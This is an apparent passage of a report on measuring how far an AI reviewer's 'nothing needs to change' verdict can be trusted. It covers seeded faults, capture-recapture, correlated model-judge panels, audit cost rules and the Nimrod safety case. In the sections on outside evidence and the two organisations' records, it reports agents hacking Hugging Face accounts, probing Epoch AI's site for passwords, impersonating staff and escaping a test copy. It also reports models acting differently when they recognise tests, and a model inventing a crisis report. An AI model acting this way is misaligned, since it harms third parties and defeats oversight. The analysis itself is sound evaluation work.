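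Planting known faults to test a reviewer is older than language models. Operators of SAGE, a Cold War air-defence system, spent whole shifts watching radar screens for very rare events. The system added artificial aircraft to the screens to keep the operators alert and to measure how many of these aircraft they noticed. In 1970, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same with programmers by hiding errors in their programs. Two years later, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors to estimate how many real ones were left. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, describes his method. Suppose a tester finds 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, along with 8 real ones. If the tester finds real errors at the same rate, those 8 are 80% of a total of 10, and 2 remain.

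Mutation testing applies the idea to automated tests. A tool makes many slightly faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). If the tests catch 45 of 60 mutants, the score is 75%. Language models can now write the mutants, and *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes what it calls the first large-scale industrial use of this approach.

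Some mutants are useless for measurement. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) excludes invalid mutants, duplicates and "equivalent" mutants, which look different from the original program but behave the same way. A reviewer is right to pass an equivalent mutant, so counting that as a miss would make the reviewer look worse than it is. The shop therefore has to confirm that each planted fault produces at least one wrong refund.

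### What a perfect score proves

A reviewer that catches all 60 seeded faults could still have a miss rate above zero. If it missed 5% of faults on average, it would catch 60 in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so after a perfect score it is reasonable to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%.

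The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Smaller tests need the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

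| Seeded faults, all caught | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A few misses raise the limit quickly. If the reviewer caught 57 of 60, its estimated miss rate would be 5%, but the upper limit would be about 12%.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of fault in the test, in the proportions that the test used. If the 60 faults consisted of ten each of six kinds, a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of up to 26% for any one kind. It would set no limit for kinds that weren't in the test. The trials also have to use separate faults. Running the same planted fault through the reviewer 60 times would show how consistently it catches that fault, but would reveal little about how well it catches others.

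Applying the rule to the thirty quiet nights would be a mistake, because the result, 3/30 or 10%, is a limit on how often the reviewer reports a fault, and a vacuous reviewer would never report one. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows they are there.

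The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use it in later calculations to be on the safe side may get worse answers. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 of 60 faults and another catches 20 of 20. Their limits are 5% and 14%, so an owner who treated these as miss rates would prefer the first reviewer, although neither has missed a fault and the second has only had a shorter test. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the miss rate and working with the full range of possible rates. If every miss rate was equally likely before the test, the expected miss rate after 60 catches in 60 is 1.6%. Reviewers' weak results on difficult patches justify a more pessimistic starting assumption, which would give a higher figure. The owner can then use the chosen figure in the formula for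 the chance of a fault after a no-change verdict.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer finds planted faults about as often as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by the software-reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors, who argued that planted errors are much easier to find. In the example of Mills's method, the tester found 80% of the planted errors and 8 real ones, which gave an estimate of 2 real errors left. If real errors are only half as easy to find, those 8 are 40% of a total of 20, and 12 are left.

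Mutation testing gives a partial answer, based on the assumptions that most faulty programs are almost correct and that a test able to catch a simple fault will usually catch more complicated ones too. *LLMorpheus* (2024) cites studies showing that when one set of tests catches more mutants than another, it is also likely to catch more real faults. So seeded faults can help an owner choose between two reviewers even if the exact miss rate is wrong. But mutation tools make only a limited set of changes, so some real faults have no counterpart among the mutants.

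The hardest faults are the main concern, because a reviewer could do well on a typical mixture of faults and still miss nearly all the difficult ones. Hamidi (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected over 6,000 faulty programs that language models had written. Most of the faults were fairly easy to catch. Tests tended to miss the difficult ones, whether they were designed to run every line, cover every branch or catch mutants, and designing them to catch mutants worked only slightly better than the other two approaches.

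One remedy is to choose seeds that existing checks already miss. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model receives a task, a correct program and the program's ordinary tests. It must then write a faulty version that passes all of those tests but fails at least one test in a hidden, stronger set. The shop could likewise plant faults that pass its identity and amount checks but break a rule on page two of the policy, as the final-sale refund does. Past incidents are also good seeds because they really happened. But if the owner has already added a guard against one, catching it again shows only that the guard still works.

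### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture–recapture estimates the number of undiscovered faults without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half the deer in the second group have marks, the first group was probably about half of the population.

For a review, two reviewers examine the same system separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 faults in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If it finds half of all faults, its 15 must come from a total of 30. In general:

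estimated total = (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) ÷ faults found by both

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain.

The estimate assumes that the two reviewers are independent, and shared blind spots break this assumption. If the system also has 20 faults that neither reviewer can see, because both read the policy through the same loader, their findings and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50 and 25 faults remain undiscovered instead of 5. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. If some faults are obvious, both reviewers will find them, and the large overlap makes it look as if few remain.

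Experiments with human reviewers mostly found this kind of underestimate. Briand and colleagues took inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA and compared the estimates with the known number of defects in each document. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find had a typical error of 5% to 16%. An earlier experiment by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults when its assumptions fail.

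The error can also go in the other direction. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) got estimates that were too low after one inspection but too high after two. Even a rough estimate can be useful. El Emam and Laitenberger studied inspections by only two people and concluded that using the estimate to decide whether to inspect again works better than never inspecting again.

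A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is poor evidence that few faults remain. If both reviewers conclude that nothing needs to change, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. It also gives no answer when both find faults but none in common. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes such a case, in which one AI tool built a piece of work and another audited it. The lack of overlap could mean that many faults remain or that the two tools were good at finding different things. Seeded faults would help show which.

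### Faults that nobody has thought of

A more basic limitation of seeded faults is that people can plant only the faults they have thought of. In 12 of Wu's first 15 incidents, the cause was in a category that no check had ever covered. More careful versions of the existing checks would not have helped, and probably no one would have planted those faults in a test.

The study left out the faults that the checks caught, so those 12 incidents don't show that seeding can't cover 80% of all faults. Suppose the system had 100 faults. The checks caught 85, all in foreseen categories, and the other 15 became incidents, 12 of them in unforeseen categories. A reviewer that missed 5% of the foreseen faults and all 12 unforeseen ones would miss about 16% overall. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 processes, this would raise the chance of a fault after a no-change verdict from 2.3% to about 7%. The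 figure of 100 is invented and the real number is unknown, but even a modest share of unforeseen faults can account for most of the faults a good reviewer misses.

Checking results directly can reveal such faults, because a person can see that a refund is wrong without guessing the cause in advance. If the shop's owner compares 60 randomly chosen refunds with the full policy and finds no errors, then by the rule of three the owner can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of refunds are wrong. This covers errors from every cause, including causes nobody has imagined, provided the owner can recognise a wrong refund. Direct checking works less well for rare faults. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one refund in 5,000 is wrong, the owner would need to check about 15,000.

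Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's messages as a user would, with no programming allowed. Wu looked at how many alerts were unnecessary, how late messages arrived, how much useful information they contained and how good the replies were. Wu reports that this weekly reading kept revealing more silent failures than the automated checks did. Someone reading as a user compares the result with what they wanted, so they can notice that yesterday's analysis never arrived even if no automated check covers it.

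The reader has to know what a correct result looks like. A customer who gets a refund for a final-sale kettle has no reason to complain, so the shop needs a reader who knows the policy. Language models can also hide an error by turning it into convincing text. In one of Wu's incidents, error messages ended up among the notes the assistant was supposed to analyse. The model turned them into a confident report about an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a normal digest. (This was before the real break-in at Hugging Face in July.) Someone who judged only whether the digest was fluent and on time would have accepted it, but checking a few of its claims against their sources would have exposed the error.

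Adversarial review looks for unforeseen faults before they happen. Wu asks, "what could break that we would not notice?" In one exercise, the operators damaged the system in 16 ways, of which ten repeated known incidents and six tested suspected blind spots. The checks didn't catch all 16 on the first run, but they did after the operators added guards. The second result can't be used to estimate a miss rate because the operators built the new guards with those scenarios in mind. The first run was more informative, and a new measurement would need scenarios that the people building the guards hadn't seen.

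Testing a system where it will actually run can reveal further faults. Wu developed the assistant on Linux but ran it on a Mac, and several failures appeared only on the Mac. For the shop, a tester could order a few items through the live website and request refunds, including one that the policy forbids. This would expose the shortened policy even if no one suspected the loader.

An AI model can do some of this work too. Wu added a daily "observer" that criticises the previous day's messages, and it found real problems, including an invented claim and two bugs in its own code. But it also had a faulty file path, and it wrongly reported that some messages had been cut off because it had seen only part of them. The miss rate and false alarm rate of an observer like this are unknown, so it also needs to be tested with seeded faults before anyone relies on it when it reports no problems.

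## What makes a second opinion independent?

Wu's daily observer gave a second opinion on the assistant's messages. Such an opinion is most useful when the two reviewers make mistakes on different cases. Reviewers can differ in several ways, and each difference removes some shared errors but not others.

| What differs | Shared error this can remove | Shared error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the review starts in a new conversation | Leniency towards work the model has just produced | Anything the model doesn't know or can't see |
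| Prompt | Errors caused by wording, such as an instruction that assumes a failure | Mistakes the model makes however someone asks |
| Model | Gaps and habits from one model's training | Mistakes that most models make |
| Evidence: the reviewer runs the code or reads the database | Errors in the text that both reviewers would otherwise read | Errors that the new source also contains |
| Organisation | One company's interests and the gaps in its records | Gaps in records that one organisation supplies to the other |

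An owner can have any of these differences without the others. For example, an auditor from another company who reads the refund policy through the shop's loader will see only page one, just as the nightly reviewer does.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers tried to create independence long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and the majority output is treated as correct. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that separate teams are expected to make different mistakes, so when one of three versions fails, the other two can outvote it. Because writing every program several times is expensive, the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, but people are trying it again now that language models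 write programs cheaply.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. According to the engineer Ganssle, each version then went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) add that each version was extremely reliable by itself, which makes the number of joint failures more striking.

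Programs can fail together more often than chance would predict even if their programmers didn't copy from one another. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random half of those, and none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of the total, or ten times as many.

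The second program is still worth having in this example, because joint failures are half as common as single ones. The experiment covered only one programming problem, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work. But the result still shows that we can't assume independence just because people worked separately.

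Testing the assumption that failures are independent is practical for common failures but not for very rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it at the reliability that life-critical software needs. By the rule of three, showing that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

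### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation between two reviewers' errors, r, is 0 if one reviewer's errors reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if both always err on the same cases. In the example with hard inputs, it is 0.47. For n reviewers:

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from how averaging reduces random error. Averaging n independent votes cuts the variance, a measure of spread, to 1/n of a single vote's variance. If the votes have a correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of a single vote's. The effective number is how many independent votes would give the same reduction. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8, independent votes.

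| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2 |

However many reviewers an owner adds, the total can't exceed 1/r.

The formula assumes that every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, and researchers usually put in the average over all pairs. The average can mislead when the pairs differ a lot. Suppose nine of ten reviewers are exact copies and the tenth is independent of them. The average correlation is 0.8, so the formula gives the ten votes a value of 1.2 independent votes. Discarding eight of the copies would leave two independent votes, which is better than all ten.

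The effective number is also only a rough guide to how far to trust a no-change verdict. In the earlier example of thirty quiet nights, where most faults were like the shortened policy, the errors have a correlation of about 0.5, so the thirty verdicts count as about two independent ones. Two independent verdicts would lower the chance of a fault from 30% to 16%, but these thirty lower it only to 20%. The estimates differ because the correlation averages over sound and faulty processes, while the danger comes from faulty processes that every session passes.

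### Panels of language models

Many developers ask several language models to judge the same work and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

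The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. A method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

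Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on roughly 0.02%. An owner who trusts a process because nine reviewers approved it is relying on this kind of agreement.

Changing the prompt hardly helped. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the answer options or making the output more random still left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason before they answered reduced this to 1.94, which Kohli suggests is because shared reasoning amplifies the errors they have in common.

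Choosing models from different companies also did little to make their votes independent. Pairs from the same company had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. A smaller panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.93 independent votes. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

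Variety helped other panels more. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel also beat every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors among ten open models, though changing the family made a clear difference on one dataset.

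| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2, calculated from the votes | 3.5 |

Reasonable disagreement with the human majority may explain some of the apparent errors in Kohli's main test, but not all of them, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on another task with fixed answers. A more serious limitation is that all of Kohli's tasks were short choices between fixed options. Kohli warns that correlations may differ for code review. They also can't be assumed to hold for current models reviewing long trajectories. A team can find out by running the intended reviewers on seeded faults and counting how often they miss the same ones.

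### Another reader or another source

A fresh context removes much of the self-attribution bias, and it is so easy to provide that there is rarely a reason not to. But it isn't enough, because the reviewers Kaddour and colleagues tested had fresh contexts and could still barely tell good patches from bad ones.

New evidence helps much only if it covers faults the first reviewer couldn't see. In the earlier calculation, the shop's process has a 22% chance of a fault after one no-change verdict, and a second reading of the same records lowers that to 21%. If the owner instead compares the text the agent receives with the original files, and this catches 90% of faults like the shortened policy and flags nothing else, the chance falls to about 5%. A check that catches 90% of the other faults but none like the shortened policy leaves the chance at 21%.

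Pelykh's *We Thought Our AI Reviews Were 98.6% Valid. Independent Validation Said 69%*, a small software development study that has not been peer-reviewed, describes 449 code reviews written with AI in nine days. An AI grader that read only the text of the reviews rated 98.6% of them valid. Pelykh then had 40 separate AI sessions compare the reviews' claims with the actual code changes, and they rated 68.9% fully valid. One review discussed setup code that didn't exist in the 7,362 lines it was supposed to describe. The first grader couldn't have detected this mistake, because nothing in the review's text revealed it.

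But the 30-point gap exaggerates the effect. The second round used stricter categories, and it rated another 22% of reviews "partially valid", mostly because they made correct points but missed other problems. In the first round, the grader only had to say whether a review was technically valid, so some of the partially valid reviews might have passed by that standard. No person checked the second round's answers, and AI sessions reading the same code can share errors too. The invented setup code is better evidence than the percentages because anyone can search the code for it.

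The earlier test of self-graded answers gives stronger support, because looking up outside evidence corrected the grades far better than asking a second model did. The telecom tasks, where the customer could inspect the system, also support this, but less clearly.

Outside evidence can mislead a reviewer who infers too much from it. NIST, the US standards agency, found that OpenAI's o3 had solved some SWE-bench tasks by looking up how someone else had later fixed the same bug. The code worked and passed the tests, but this was weak evidence of whether o3 could fix a new bug. Singapore AISI (2026), a government institute for AI safety, points out that the final result can also hide improper handling of sensitive information. A reviewer needs the trajectory as well as the database, because only the trajectory can show whether the agent read other customers' records to make a refund.

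### When there is nothing to look up

Sometimes no outside record contains the answer. If a customer's photo shows a cracked kettle, the shop's database can't establish whether it cracked in the post or the customer dropped it. Kohli's sentence pairs are similar, because everything relevant is in the text and the question is how to interpret it. In such cases, the only second opinion available is another reader's, and the panel results suggest that adding more models won't help much.

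Choosing one reader carefully may do more than adding readers. On another of Kohli's sets of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the nine-model panel 77.7%. To find out which model is best, an owner needs cases that people have already judged, and using AI judges doesn't remove that need. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, correcting for the judge's biases can at most halve the number of cases with known answers needed for a measurement.

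Human readers may also be less alike than models. On Kohli's sentence pairs, ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. The comparison is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and because the same people supplied the correct answers. It still makes sense to send some photos to a person, and disagreement within a panel of models can help choose them. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 63.1% of the time when the judges disagreed and 90.9% when they all agreed, though agreement is only weak reassurance.

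An owner can also produce new evidence. The shop could ask for the kettle back, or send test parcels and see how many kettles arrive cracked. The parcels would show how common such damage is but couldn't settle one customer's claim.

AI developers have the same difficulty with a much larger question: whether a model will behave as intended in every situation it might meet, when nobody can test them all. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three substitutes: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Each can miss something, but OpenAI argues that together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

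These methods differ more from one another than three readers of one transcript would, because each produces new behaviour to examine. They can still share a fault, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which could affect both the fixed tests and the attempts to provoke it. In one study, OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still help compare models, but the scores would have been a poor estimate of how often any one model misbehaved.

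### Two organisations, two sets of records

An outside organisation has different interests, but it often depends on the organisation it is reviewing for evidence. METR's investigators received the broader set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), MINT Research's summary of the investigation, notes that major findings emerged only after that. OpenAI also chose which dates METR would examine.

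Other researchers worked from records that OpenAI didn't control. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a public web security service and found signs of agent activity at least two months older than the incidents already known. They linked at least some of the activity on the service to agents that others had traced to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that another outside researcher found agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send unusual files to the company's servers from 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the events of that day, but researchers who reviewed the evidence said the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had reported.

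In a smaller incident, each side wrote a report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. Trajectory Labs tests AI systems for unsafe behaviour. In October 2026, Trajectory asked agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and test logs.

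According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, Epoch noticed the activity and opened a message line for the agents. The line received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory found the same activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Both organisations published their accounts on 13 November, and Neely (2026) compares them in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

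| | Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs |
|---|---|---|
| How it found out | Activity on its website | The agents' transcripts |
| What it could establish | What the agents sent to the site, and that they reached no private data | What the agents' task was and which model they ran on |
| Failures it admitted | None reported | No permission from Epoch, missing safeguards, and a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave |
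| What it proposed | Consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards | Strictly isolated test environments, even when the test isn't about hacking |

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory made an admission about permission and safeguards and proposed isolated environments. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

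The two accounts independently support some claims but not others. Web traffic and transcripts are separate records, so when both show agents probing the site on 20 October, an error in one can't explain the other. But only Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch repeated this without verifying it, so the two reports count as one source for the model's identity.

The organisations also worked together after the first day, agreeing to continue on a local copy of the website. Some agents escaped the copy on 23 October by finding the real site's address. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. By then it was a participant as well as an injured party, so its account of the later tests deserves a little less weight as a check on Trajectory's.

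Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. He admits that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. His explanation fits the events that both could see, since leaving one out would have been risky. It fits the gap in oversight less well, because Epoch could hardly have learned from its web traffic that a manager at Trajectory was on leave.

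## When can the verdict be acted on, and what must the report contain?

An outside audit costs money, and the refund shop can't pay for one every time its reviewer reports that nothing needs to change. A simple rule is to accept the verdict without an audit when:

chance of a remaining fault × cost of the fault < cost of the audit

Suppose a fault would cost the shop $10,000 and an audit costs $500. The audit is worth paying for if the chance of a fault is above 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. After a no-change verdict from the weak reviewer in the earlier calculation, the chance is 22% and the expected loss is $2,200, so the shop should pay for the audit. After the same verdict from the strong reviewer, the chance is 2.3% and the expected loss is $230, so the audit would cost more than it saves on average.

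Accepting a verdict under this rule doesn't mean the process is sound. If an owner had 100 such processes and accepted the strong reviewer's verdict on all of them, about two would be faulty, at an average cost of $23,000. The owner would still save money, because auditing all 100 would cost $50,000.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the audit would find any fault. If it would find only some, its average saving is the chance of a fault, times the share of faults it finds, times the cost of a fault. In the earlier example, most of the shop's possible faults resembled the shortened policy, which the reviewer can't detect. The reviewer catches most other faults, so 90% of those that remain after its no-change verdict are like the shortened policy. An auditor who reads the policy through the same loader would miss these too. Even if that auditor catches 90% of the other kinds,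 the audit finds only 9% of the remaining faults and saves an average of $200, which is less than its $500 price. An audit that compares the loaded text with the original file saves an average of $1,800 if it catches 90% of faults like the shortened policy.

The rule also assumes that the owner knows what a fault would cost, which depends mostly on how long it lasts. A fault that wastes $50 a day costs $10,000 if it goes unnoticed for 200 days, but only $350 if customer complaints reveal it after a week. Customers are unlikely to report a refund they weren't owed, so that kind of fault could last for years. The owner can also easily leave rare, expensive errors out of the estimate. Princeton researchers who tested the reliability of AI agents found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, and warn that even infrequent severe failures can be costly.

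Finally, the rule needs a limit on the possible loss. If a fault could cause $1 billion of damage, a 2.3% chance of one is an expected loss of $23 million, so the rule favours a $500 audit. But even if the audit lowers the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is still $1 million, and the rule can't be used to decide whether to run the process at all.

No reviewer could ever qualify for an exemption from the audit, either. The chance of a fault after a no-change verdict would have to be below one in two million. With the earlier base rate of 30% and false alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer's miss rate would have to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to catch nearly three million different seeded faults without a miss to demonstrate that rate.

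Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A shop that loses $10,000 on one decision can make it back on the next fifty, but a bankrupt company has no later decisions, and no later saving compensates for a death. The blogger Zvi makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's training runs in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he considers damage with no limit a very different situation. If a system could cause damage with no limit, its owner should remove its ability to do so before running it, or not run it.

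### What a credible report contains

To use the rule, the owner needs more from the reviewer than a verdict. A credible no-change report has seven parts.

| Part | Why the owner needs it |
|---|---|
| Scope: the process, software version and period under review | Otherwise people may apply the verdict to something that nobody reviewed |
| Evidence the reviewer actually read | The owner may notice a gap that the reviewer can't see |
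| What the reviewer couldn't inspect | "No complaints" and "the complaints folder wouldn't open" would otherwise look the same |
| Measured miss rate, with the kinds of fault in the test | Without it, nobody can calculate the chance that a fault remains |
| Strongest rival explanation: how the process could be faulty and still look sound | It points the owner to the most useful next check |
| What would have changed the verdict | If no finding could have changed it, the review was a guaranteed pass |
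| Expiry date | Models, tools, policies and customers change |

The following two reports from the refund agent's nightly review are invented. This is the weak one:

> I carefully reviewed today's refunds. The agent verified every customer's identity, all tool calls succeeded and every refund followed the policy. The process is robust and nothing needs to change.

And this is the strong one:

> I found no reason to change how the agent checks identities, finds orders or calculates amounts, but I can't confirm that it applies the whole refund policy. This verdict covers 1,000 requests on 3 March, with the current model and harness. I read 120 trajectories chosen at random, all 14 that ended in an error, and one page of refund policy, as supplied by the loader. I didn't inspect the original policy file or the bank's records, and I was denied access to the complaints folder. In my last test,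 I caught 57 of 60 seeded faults and raised false alarms on 6 of 60 sound copies, but none of the faults was in the policy loader. The agent and I read the same policy text, so the strongest rival explanation for my verdict is that the text is incomplete and wrong refunds looked correct to both of us. I would have changed the verdict if I had found a refund that broke a rule in the text I read, or an amount that didn't match the order. The verdict expires on 10 March, or as soon as anyone changes the model, prompts, tools or policy.

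The reviewer in the strong report still misses the fault, because it has no information about the policy's second page. But the owner knows about that page, and can see from the words "one page" that something is wrong. The owner couldn't see the problem from the weak report's statement that "every refund followed the policy".

The test results also let the owner apply the cost rule. If every miss rate was equally likely before the test, the expected miss rate after 57 catches in 60 is 6.5%. With the same base rate and false alarm rate as before, the chance of a remaining fault is 3.0% and the expected loss is about $300, so a $500 audit isn't worthwhile for the kinds of fault in the test. The test provides no figure for faults in the loader, but the owner can cover much of that gap by comparing two page counts, which takes almost no effort.

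A model can easily write a report in this form without having done the work, so the owner shouldn't let the reviewer fill in every part. The harness can list which files the reviewer opened and which of its requests were refused. Whoever seeded the faults can supply the test results, and a program can withdraw the verdict on its expiry date. The reviewer then writes only the parts that need judgement, such as the rival explanation.

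### A safety case for an aircraft assumed to be safe

Other industries have long required reports of this kind, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The history of one military aircraft shows that such a document can be worth very little.

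On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, in an independent role. The British government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was scathing about the safety case. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, cost more than £400,000, and "missed the key dangers".

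Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The aircraft was in fact dangerous, and they would probably have concluded it was safe whatever its condition, so their conclusion was almost no evidence of safety.

The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, too. In a later speech, published by Judiciary UK as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that the aircraft was ageing and increasingly hard to maintain, that the ministry kept postponing its retirement, and that the RAF had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s. Much of the good record therefore came from years when the aircraft was younger and used less. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s also hadn't alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave called this the normalization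 of deviance, Vaughan's term for what happened before the *Challenger* disaster.

A bad safety case can be worse than none. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case gave people a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the actual risks. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave also found faults in "a significant proportion" of the Ministry of Defence's safety cases, including their bureaucratic length.

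Defenders of safety cases can answer that people failed to use them properly. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wrote that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Haddon-Cave seems to have agreed. He described the Nimrod's safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which implies that a proper one could have worked. In *Zen and safety cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on a person's attitude. He also reminded his audience that he had recommended using PowerPoint less, because it led people to watch instead of think.

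This defence is fair, and one accident can't show how often safety cases fail. But if the value of a safety case depends on its authors' attitude, a reader can't judge it by its length, cost or completeness. The seven-part report has the same weakness. An owner can partly test for this by planting a fault, asking for the full report as usual, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*, a 2014 presentation by the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the military aviation regulator. The new name might have helped a little by pointing authors to what could go wrong. For an AI reviewer, though, a neutral request for evidence on both sides is safer, because a request that assumed failure led some models in the board-game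 experiment to invent a broken rule.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

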